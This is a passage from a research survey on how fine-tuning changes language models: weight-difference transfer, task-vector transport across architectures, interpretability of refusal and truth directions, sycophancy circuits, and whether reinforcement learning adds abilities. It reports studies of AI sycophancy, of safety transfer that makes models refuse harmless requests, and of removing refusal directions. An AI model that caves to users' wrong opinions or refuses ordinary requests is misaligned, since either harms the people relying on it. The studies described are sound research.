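| Untuned | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + difference from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + difference from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + difference from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + difference from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + difference from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
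| Tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The neighbouring checkpoint's difference raised the last checkpoint's score from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly above direct tuning. The earliest checkpoint's difference instead lowered the score to 19.6, and the second's lowered it to 17.3. On the competition problems in MATH500, the earliest difference lowered the last checkpoint's score only from 16.6 to 15.6, though that score was already low.

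*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* concludes that strong models make better use of a transferred difference and that transfer works best between models whose weights are close. The second conclusion fits the collapse well, but the failures in the lower left of the table may have a simpler cause. Midtraining raised the untuned score from 24.4 to 64.5, so much of the late models' mathematical ability came from midtraining. A late model's difference contains only what changed after midtraining, so adding it to a checkpoint from before midtraining does not transfer most of that ability.

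A further experiment supports this reading. Adding the full post-training difference of OLMo 2 to checkpoint 3 raised IFEval from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the official tuned model's 75.6. GSM8K rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, while the official model scored 85.3. Most of the gain in instruction following therefore transferred, but most of the gain in mathematics did not. The same difference did nothing useful for a checkpoint that scored 2.5 on GSM8K and 25 on MMLU, where guessing would also give 25.

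Further tuning reversed the damage from a harmful transfer. The last checkpoint scored 19.6 with the earliest difference added. Tuning it further on the mathematics examples raised the score to 78.6, compared with 75.5 for tuning without the transfer. The difference came from an earlier run over the same examples, so part of this advantage may just reflect more training in total.

### Linear connectivity

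Two models are linearly connected if every blend of their weights, from 90% of one and 10% of the other to half and half, works about as well as the originals. If the blends in the middle produce nonsense, a barrier lies between them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define its height as the highest loss along the way minus the loss of the worse original:

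$$\Delta L = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L\bigl((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\bigr) - \max\bigl(L(\theta_1), L(\theta_2)\bigr)$$

Two models with separate training histories usually have such a barrier, even if they are equally good. One reason is that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Suppose unit 1 responds to questions and unit 2 to French in one network, and the reverse in another. Both can work perfectly, but a change meant for the first network's question unit would alter the second network's French unit. A layer with only ten units already has 3.6 million equivalent orders. Models that start from the same pretrained weights keep the same order. According to Song and Zheng, this is the main reason their weights can be mixed at all.

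In the OLMo 2 experiment, the evidence for connectivity is the pattern of successful transfers, since the loss along the lines between models wasn't measured. Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, measured that loss between base models and their own tuned versions, rather than between an old base and a new one, and found no sharp barriers. Adding a transferred difference to the new base also gives the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are the old base, the old tuned model and the new base. Low loss along the sides joining those three models doesn't guarantee low loss at the fourth corner.

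Moving an adaptation can also fail between closely related models. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, trained a LoRA correction on a base model with 2,000 mathematics problems and added it to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The average over five mathematics tests rose from 16.8 to 18.0 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 41.3 to 38.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training the tuned Qwen model directly gave a much lower average, 21.2. They then weighted each word of the example solutions by the probability that the tuned model assigned to it, so that the correction learned less from unlikely words. This raised the Qwen average to 42.9. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) likewise reports large losses when small tuning modules are added to an updated base model without retraining, and gains of up to 30% from training them with later updates in mind.

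When transferring an adaptation between models, a common origin can matter more than how the models generate text. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once over several passes, and developers often make them by converting an ordinary model. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) adds the weight changes from the ordinary model's post-training to the converted model and reports better performance without further training.

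### Models of different size or design

Llama 2 7B passes lists of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, and Llama 2 13B passes lists of 5,120. Their weight matrices have different shapes, so the weight changes from adapting one model cannot be added position by position to the other. Padding the smaller matrices with zeros would make the addition possible but not useful, because position 17 in one model has no relation to position 17 in the other.

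Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, tried to carry over what a difference does instead of the numbers themselves. Their method, Theseus, appeared in February 2026. It feeds the same inputs to both base models and records the activations, the lists of numbers that enter and leave each layer. It then looks for the rotation that best lines up one model's activations with the other's. If $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are the rotations for a layer's inputs and outputs, the difference $\tau_A$ from model A becomes, for model B,

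$$\tau_B = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, \tau_A\, R_{\text{in}}$$

In a layer with two numbers, model A might store the tone of a text in the first number and model B in the second. The rotation is then a quarter turn, and it converts a change that amplifies the first number by 0.1 in model A into one that amplifies the second number by 0.1 in model B. If model B is wider, the rotation places A's smaller space inside B's larger one.

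Allowing only rotations keeps the change at its original strength. A free fit can stretch some directions greatly when it has few inputs to learn from. In a test with 32 images, the free fit lowered a model's average accuracy from 58.8% to 42.4%, while Theseus raised it to 64.6%. With 1,600 images, Theseus reached 69.5%. Direct tuning reached 90.4%, so the transfer achieved about a third of the gain from direct tuning.

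In May 2026, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, changed what the second rotation matches. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a layer's matrix by the product of two lists: the input activations $x_t$, and the slopes $g_t$ of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Over many steps with learning rate $\eta_t$, the difference is

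$$\tau = -\sum_t \eta_t\, g_t^{\top} x_t$$

The input side of $\tau$ therefore corresponds to activations and the output side to slopes. Theseus uses activations on both sides, while the bilinear method uses slopes for the outputs. Computing these slopes requires a loss and a backward pass through both models, but it doesn't change any weights. The usual training algorithms rescale each step, so the formula is only approximate in practice.

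In a similar image test with 100 examples, the bilinear method raised accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5%, which is over half of the gain from direct tuning. Theseus reached 61.5%, but the comparison puts it at some disadvantage because Son and colleagues ran it with far fewer images than Rinaldi and colleagues used for their best results, and didn't choose the best strength $\lambda$ for each task.

Very little of this work concerns large language models. The largest language model in either paper is T5-3B, from the T5 family that Raffel and colleagues introduced in 2019. Both teams transferred its tuning for classification tasks to the smaller T5-Large, then trained a new output layer on labelled examples. With 200 examples, average accuracy was 71.1% without a transfer, 74.8% with Theseus and 76.1% with the bilinear method. With 50 examples, the bilinear method led by 6.4 points, but nearly two-thirds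 of that lead came from one of the five tasks. Only one test, a summarisation task, required a model to write text. Rinaldi and colleagues report a 36.5% relative improvement over the untuned model on that task.

*Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports moving LoRA corrections between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by matching the main directions of their weight matrices. None of these studies moved a complete assistant from one model family to another. A developer who has kept the old prompts can instead generate new answers to them and tune again, and *Heirloom* (2026) cites evidence that this can come close to retraining on the correct answers.

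### Whether safety behaviour moves too

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a model with transferred fine-tuning still refuses dangerous requests. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* contains no safety tests, so its Llama 3.1 model, which followed instructions better than Meta's version, might also comply with requests that Meta's version would refuse.

The best direct evidence is from Huang and colleagues, who gave their Chinese models 200 prompts from each of seven categories and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. After ordinary Chinese tuning, 66% of the answers in the insult category and 37.5% in the crime category were unsafe. With the chat vector instead, the figures were 13.5% and 8%, and with both they were 7.5% and 2.5%. The model with both answered every prompt in Chinese, so at least a good part of Meta's safety training carried over to another language.

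It was less robust in the Chinese model that slipped into English. At full strength, 2.5% of its answers in the insult category were unsafe, but only about a fifth of its answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese. At half strength it answered in Chinese, and the unsafe share rose to 47.5%, so some of the apparent safety may have depended on the switch to English. The test also used ordinary prompts, without the six kinds of deliberate attack that the same benchmark describes. Losing four to six points, as on MATH, hardly matters to most users of a mathematics model, but a similar gap in safety matters more because an attacker can keep trying prompts until one gets an unsafe answer.

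Some researchers therefore move safety separately. *EnchTable* (2025) extracts a safety vector by tuning a stand-in model on harmful data, then merges that vector into models tuned for other tasks. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) takes a single safety direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and builds it into the 14-billion-weight version. This made the smaller model safer than using its own direction did. The two models happen to pass lists of the same length between layers. The paper does not establish how far such directions transfer in general.

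Transferring safety tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a safety-tuned model's scores into another model's output, much as proxy-tuning does. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised refusals of harmless prompts on one test from 5.6% to 40%. Huang and colleagues did not measure such refusals, so their low rates of unsafe answers could partly reflect the same overcaution.

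## What adaptation changes inside the network

Tuning changes almost every weight by a small amount. Researchers can't tell what these changes do from the weights alone, so they run a base model and its tuned version on the same text and compare what happens inside them.

At each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Properties such as whether a statement is true often correspond to a direction in these activations, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations for true statements and subtract the average for false ones. Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a dictionary of features, such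 as "the user is joking", and describes each list of activations as a sum of a few of those features.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) used patching to compare Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their tuned versions. They paired true statements with false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had each model answer TRUE or FALSE. They then reran the false statement, replacing the activation at one token and layer with the matching activation from the true statement. If the answer moved towards TRUE, that activation carried information that affected the answer. They repeated this for every token and layer to map where each model carried such information.

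Across seven sets of statements, the map of the base Llama correlated with those of two tuned versions at between 0.979 and 0.998. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning hardly changes where a model stores facts. The correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because the researchers set the lower half of the range of effects to zero before comparing the maps. Even then, some positions differed by up to half of the scale. Patching also shows where the model uses a fact as it reads, which may not be where the weights store it.

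Du and colleagues also copied activations between the base and tuned models. Copying from base to tuned almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Apparently, the tuned model can still use the base model's representation of a fact, but tuning has added representations that the base model can't use. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a similar asymmetry with steering vectors trained by RL to improve mathematics. Vectors trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B gave the tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors trained on the tuned version gave the base model only 28% of the gain it got from its own.

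Tuning hardly changed the direction that represents truth in the model's activations. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on the base model's activations, then applied it to the tuned model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. On statements about cities, it was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a classifier trained on the tuned model itself. Steering with the base model's direction flipped the tuned model's true-or-false answers about as effectively as steering with the tuned model's own direction.

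Refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing this direction from a model's activations should stop it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. For Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
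|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Meta's tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Steering with the base model's direction barely affected Meta's model, but it made the Tülu 3 version, which comes from the same base model, refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests on its own, and 59% of harmless ones when steered with its own direction. Refusal therefore existed in a weak form before tuning, and how much of it survives seems to depend on the tuning. The test only checked whether a response began with a phrase such as "I can't", so it may have missed other kinds of refusal.

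### Information that a model doesn't use

Two models may represent truth in the same way but not use that representation equally well. *Represented but misread* compares what classifiers can read from a model's activations with the model's answers. For statements with and without "not", classifiers could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and tuning corrected this. From the middle layers on, the correction was in the activations at the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed.

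Tuning can also make answers worse. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, classifiers again separated the two well, but tuning made the models' own answers less accurate on average. In two models with saved checkpoints from each stage, the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning and involved weights in the early layers. So tuning may mainly change how the models use existing information to answer, but this change is not confined to the end of the network, which fits the earlier finding that retraining the output layer alone reproduces only part of tuning's effect.

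Experiments like these can lead readers to overestimate what a base model knows. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could often tell from the activations of base Gemma and Llama models which software tool a request needed, although those models were poor at writing the tool call. But a program given only the text of the request did about as well, so the activations may have reflected the topic of the request rather than a choice of tool.

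### Features found only in the chat model

Averaging activations can only find directions that researchers already have in mind. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, can find unexpected differences. It learns a single dictionary for both models. Each feature $j$ has one strength $f_j$ at a given token but a separate vector for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation by multiplying that model's vectors by the strengths and adding them up. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors should then show which model uses a feature:

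$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Equal lengths give 0.5. A base vector of length zero gives 1, which suggests that the feature exists only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. To keep the number of active features small, the original method adds a penalty during training:

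$$\sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

If a concept is weaker in the base model, the crosscoder can lower the penalty by shrinking the base vector to zero and accepting a small error, so the concept looks new. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept as two features, one for each model. If both vectors have length 1, one shared feature adds $f(1+1) = 2f$ to the penalty, and two separate features add $f + f = 2f$. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent such duplicates, and one of the two will look like a product of chat tuning.

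Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original method labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. They checked whether each feature's chat vector also helped to explain the base model's activations, and found that most of the features were present in the base model too. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which allows an average of 100 active features per token and doesn't penalise the length of the vectors. Learning the same feature separately for each model counts as two active features instead of one, so training discourages it. Most of the features that this crosscoder labelled as chat-only were specific to the chat model.

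Many of these features respond to things an assistant has to handle, such as harmful requests, stereotypes, questions about the model's own feelings, false claims by the user, and instructions about answer length. About 40% are active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template.

To test whether these features affect the output, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They ranked the features by how specific each was to the chat model. Near the start of a response, the top half of the features removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions, while the bottom half removed 6%. Using the chat model's activations only at the template tokens, and the base model's elsewhere, worked at least as well as adding the top half. This matches Lin and colleagues' finding that tuned and base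 models differ most at the start of an answer.

The crosscoder explained much less of the difference over whole responses. The part of the activations it didn't reconstruct had at least as much influence as the part it did. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder can't show whether tuning created a feature or made an existing one active in new situations.

### Steering a base model to reason

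Researchers can also find out what tuning adds by trying to reproduce it in the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning models, in four steps, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

1. They collected a reasoning model's written solutions and averaged its activations over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features sorted the sentences into categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
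2. They ran the base model on the same solutions and noted where it would have chosen a different next token. For each category, they trained one vector that, when added to the base model's activation at such a point, made the reasoning model's choice more likely. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.
3. They let the base model solve new problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where both models chose the same token, the software kept it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activation determined the category, and the software added the matching vector to the base model, which then chose the token.
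4. They measured how much of the difference between the two models this hybrid recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

The experiments covered nine pairs of models. The ORZ (Open-Reasoner-Zero) models learned to reason by RL, and the R1-Distill models learned by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. QwQ-32B was trained by imitation and then by RL. The first four columns of figures below are for the competition problems in MATH500, and the last is the average over three mathematics tests.

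| Reasoning model | Base model's score | Hybrid's score | Reasoning model's score | Tokens steered | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 5.9% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 4.9% | 81% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 5.9% | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 12.2% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 12.0% | −2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 12.5% | −3% |
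| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 12.9% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 23.4% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 22.7% | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for the RL models and 11% for the imitation models. The 11% matches the average over two of the three tests, but the average over all three is about 8%.

They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, while imitation teaches it new ones. They argue that the steering vectors work only if the base model already has the behaviour they are meant to trigger. Both kinds of reasoning model scored well and produced equally clear categories, so the researchers attribute the difference in recovery to the vectors. They also say this difference is to be expected, because RL reinforces what the model itself writes, while imitation trains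 it on the output of a teacher that may reason in unfamiliar ways.

### Testing the conclusion

The two groups are not always comparable. On MATH500, ORZ-1.5B scored only 58.6, while R1-Distill-1.5B scored 93.4, so steering had far less to recover in the RL model. The comparison at 32 billion weights is much better because both reasoning models started from the same base model and finished within two points of each other. There, steering gained 20.7 points towards the RL model and only 5.4 towards the imitation model. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore probably real, at least for these models.

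The base model reasons only with the reasoning model's help in this experiment. The reasoning model determines where to intervene and which vector to use, and its token choices also trained the network that sets the strength. Knowing where to intervene could help a lot by itself, because the software steers exactly where the base model is about to depart from a better model's solution, for example by writing down a wrong sum.

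In control experiments on two of the RL models, Venhoff and colleagues kept the timing but chose the category at random, and recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When they replaced the trained vectors with random directions, the hybrid did worse than the base model. The improvement therefore depends on the specific vectors, and the base model can evidently carry out many of the steps when a better model chooses them. These results don't show that the base model could solve the same problems without that guidance, or that RL never adds an ability. Researchers also sample many answers from the base model to study whether RL adds abilities.

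A steering vector can also raise scores largely by changing how the answer begins. Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which closed more than half of the gap to full RL training. Its main effect was to make the answer start with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors act much earlier in the network, and their controls make it unlikely that a better opening explains most of the 76%, but it could explain some of it.

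The low recovery for imitation is weaker evidence. Adding one vector per category at one layer did not reproduce the behaviour, but the base model might still have it in a form that requires coordinated changes in several layers. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of their method could explain the result. Recovery was higher for the two largest imitation models than for the smaller ones. They suggest that larger base models can already use more of the teacher's methods, so imitation adds less.

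Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the new features more directly in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, training the same Qwen base models by RL and by imitation on identical data. The base and tuned models shared most features, but imitation quickly added many specialised ones, while RL made smaller and more gradual changes. This supports Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion. However, the study's crosscoders used a kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues had found exaggerates the number of new features, so some of the features attributed to imitation may already have been in the base model.

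In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the BatchTopK rule and found that the student model gained no new features in three experiments. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and a teacher model scores every token. Over 98% of the features the student often used changed in frequency by less than 20%. When the teacher was an RL-trained version of the student, the features that changed most included some that respond to words such as "Wait" and "So", where a solution moves to its next step.

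More surprisingly, ordinary imitation of a teacher's solutions before the distillation added no features either. The teacher in that experiment was an RL-trained model with 4 billion weights, while Shi and colleagues used solutions written by a separate, stronger model. Whether imitation adds features may depend on how different the teacher is from the student. But even after distillation, Yu and colleagues' student closed only 46% of the gap with its teacher, so it might have needed new features to catch up.

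### Backtracking

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the imitation models that Venhoff and colleagues could not reproduce by steering.

They ran the base Llama on the reasoning model's solutions and averaged its activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the overall average gave a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made the model backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect. The reasoning model's own direction, which pointed much the same way (cosine similarity 0.74), didn't make the base model backtrack either.

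The direction did not directly raise the score of the word "Wait", so it was not simply a signal to write that word. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept, which tuning connected to a new behaviour. If so, imitation can build a new mechanism from an old representation, and it is misleading to ask only whether the mechanism was already there.

The direction explains only part of backtracking. It was active in many other places, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues also tested only one reasoning model.

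### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Researchers often blame tuning for this, because people who rate responses may prefer those that agree with them. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions that it answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a run without the opinion, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the correct answer.

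Heads in the first half of the network carried the user's opinion, and later heads retrieved the answer. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model, seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same, and the answer heads were almost unchanged. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original preference. So pretraining had produced most of the mechanism, and tuning more than doubled the effect of the opinion heads. Some of that increase may come from the format, however, because the tuned model's questions were in the chat template and the base model's were in plain text.

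In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show that the measured effect of tuning on sycophancy depends on the prompt format. Most of the base models they tested could barely answer questions in chat format, so misleading hints had few correct answers to change, and tuning seemed to make models more sycophantic. When the base and tuned versions both received plain text, tuning made four of the six models significantly less likely to follow a misleading hint. Stronger opinion heads therefore don't necessarily make a model more sycophantic overall.

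A little tuning was enough to bring out this behaviour in chat format. Gupta and colleagues tuned the base Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained misleading hints. It then followed such hints at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Even without tuning, putting eight ordinary chat exchanges before the question raised the rate from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. Copying some of the base model's weights for the relevant heads into tuned models hardly changed the behaviour, so the difference seems to come mostly from what those heads receive from other parts of the network.

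RL can further increase the influence of misleading hints. Gupta and colleagues compared Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models before and after their final RL stage, and this influence grew in 12 of 13 tests. They then swapped the two versions' attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, in six middle layers. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the swap moved its influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. But the increase isn't inevitable. Meta tuned the same base model as Tülu 3 8B with a different recipe, and a misleading hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's version than in Tülu 3 8B.

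## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacks

In the steering experiments, base models recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning (RL) but only 11% of the improvement from imitation, which suggests that RL mainly makes better use of existing abilities. A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts at a problem and see whether it ever finds the answer.

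### How checkable rewards train a model

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for instance eight.
2. A program checks the answers. Answer $y_i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group's average $\bar r$:

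$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

4. The software shifts the weights in the direction $\sum_i \hat A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. This makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

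If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards for that problem do not change the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often with the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn. If the model is right once in a million attempts, for example, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight contains a right answer.

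RL can reward only answers that the model writes, but it may still teach the model to solve a problem that it never answers correctly at first. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewards on easier problems may raise the chance of a right answer to a harder one until the model starts to find it.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After RL, it has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40.

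| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 2% | 54% |
| Pass@16 | 28% | 60% |
| Pass@256 | 99% | 60% |

The tuned model is far better when each model gets one attempt per problem, but the base model starts to solve more problems than the tuned one at 46 attempts. The tuned model can no longer solve 40 of the problems.

Drawing exactly $k$ answers would give a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one:

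$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two right answers among 256, for example, pass@128 for that problem is 75%.

### Base models that overtake their tuned versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew such curves for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and for RL-tuned versions of them. On six sets of mathematics problems, the RL models solved more with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics with images, although the RL runs there started from models that were already tuned. The paper was a runner-up for best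 paper at the NeurIPS conference.

They also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the RL model solved 20, and the model it started from solved all but one of those.

Imitation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model by a wide margin at every number of attempts, which agrees with the steering experiments. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL depends on pretraining because a model without it would almost never write anything worth rewarding. In their view, pretraining also limits RL, because the model mostly samples what pretraining made likely, and its more unusual attempts tend to be nonsense that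 earns no reward.

The size of the loss varied a good deal. In their own experiments, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems. In this comparison, pass@256 ended within about two points of the base model's, and sometimes above it. They then ran GRPO for longer:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
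|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4 points. In this later part of the run, the model seems to have been memorising the training problems more than learning mathematics.

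### Lucky guesses and short training runs

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess. The base model then had a valid solution for 5 of 6 rarely solved problems, and the RL model for 4 of 6. The base model still overtook the RL model on the remaining 18 AIME problems, and also in programming, where guessing rarely passes a full set of tests. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the general pattern, though the AIME evidence rests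 on very few problems.

Another objection is that the RL runs were too short. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project, as evidence that longer and carefully controlled RL can extend what a model is able to solve. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, also cite it as a case where new abilities seem to emerge, although they found none in their own experiments. But pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer, so length alone is evidently not enough. Their results also depended on the training settings. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, while a penalty for moving away from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. Nobody has published comparable curves for the far larger RL runs behind the leading companies' models.

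The choice of problems also matters. Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary RL lowered their average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 0.5 points, but individual results varied widely. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500. This variation makes it hard to draw any general rule about RL from the results.

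They then tried to overcome the problem of groups in which every answer fails. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to them, and continued with RL. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. Because the teacher supplied the first solutions, the result shows that a few examples can help RL get started on hard problems but doesn't show that RL can find such solutions alone.

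Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt. An older model of similar size and origin scored 94% in Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments. Perhaps many answers were cut off or in the wrong format. If so, some of the gain would come from fixing those problems.

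### Composing known skills

A model that can reverse a word and can add a letter to the end of one may still fail to do both in sequence, which is called composition. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL teaches models new skills by teaching them to combine existing ones. In their controlled experiments, RL taught a model to combine skills it already had, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not. According to the paper's discussion page, the gap between the models may shrink with more attempts on easy problems but widens dramatically on difficult ones. If so, an average over many easy problems could hide a new ability.

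Whether the RL problems require combining skills seems to matter a great deal. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new kind of strategy.

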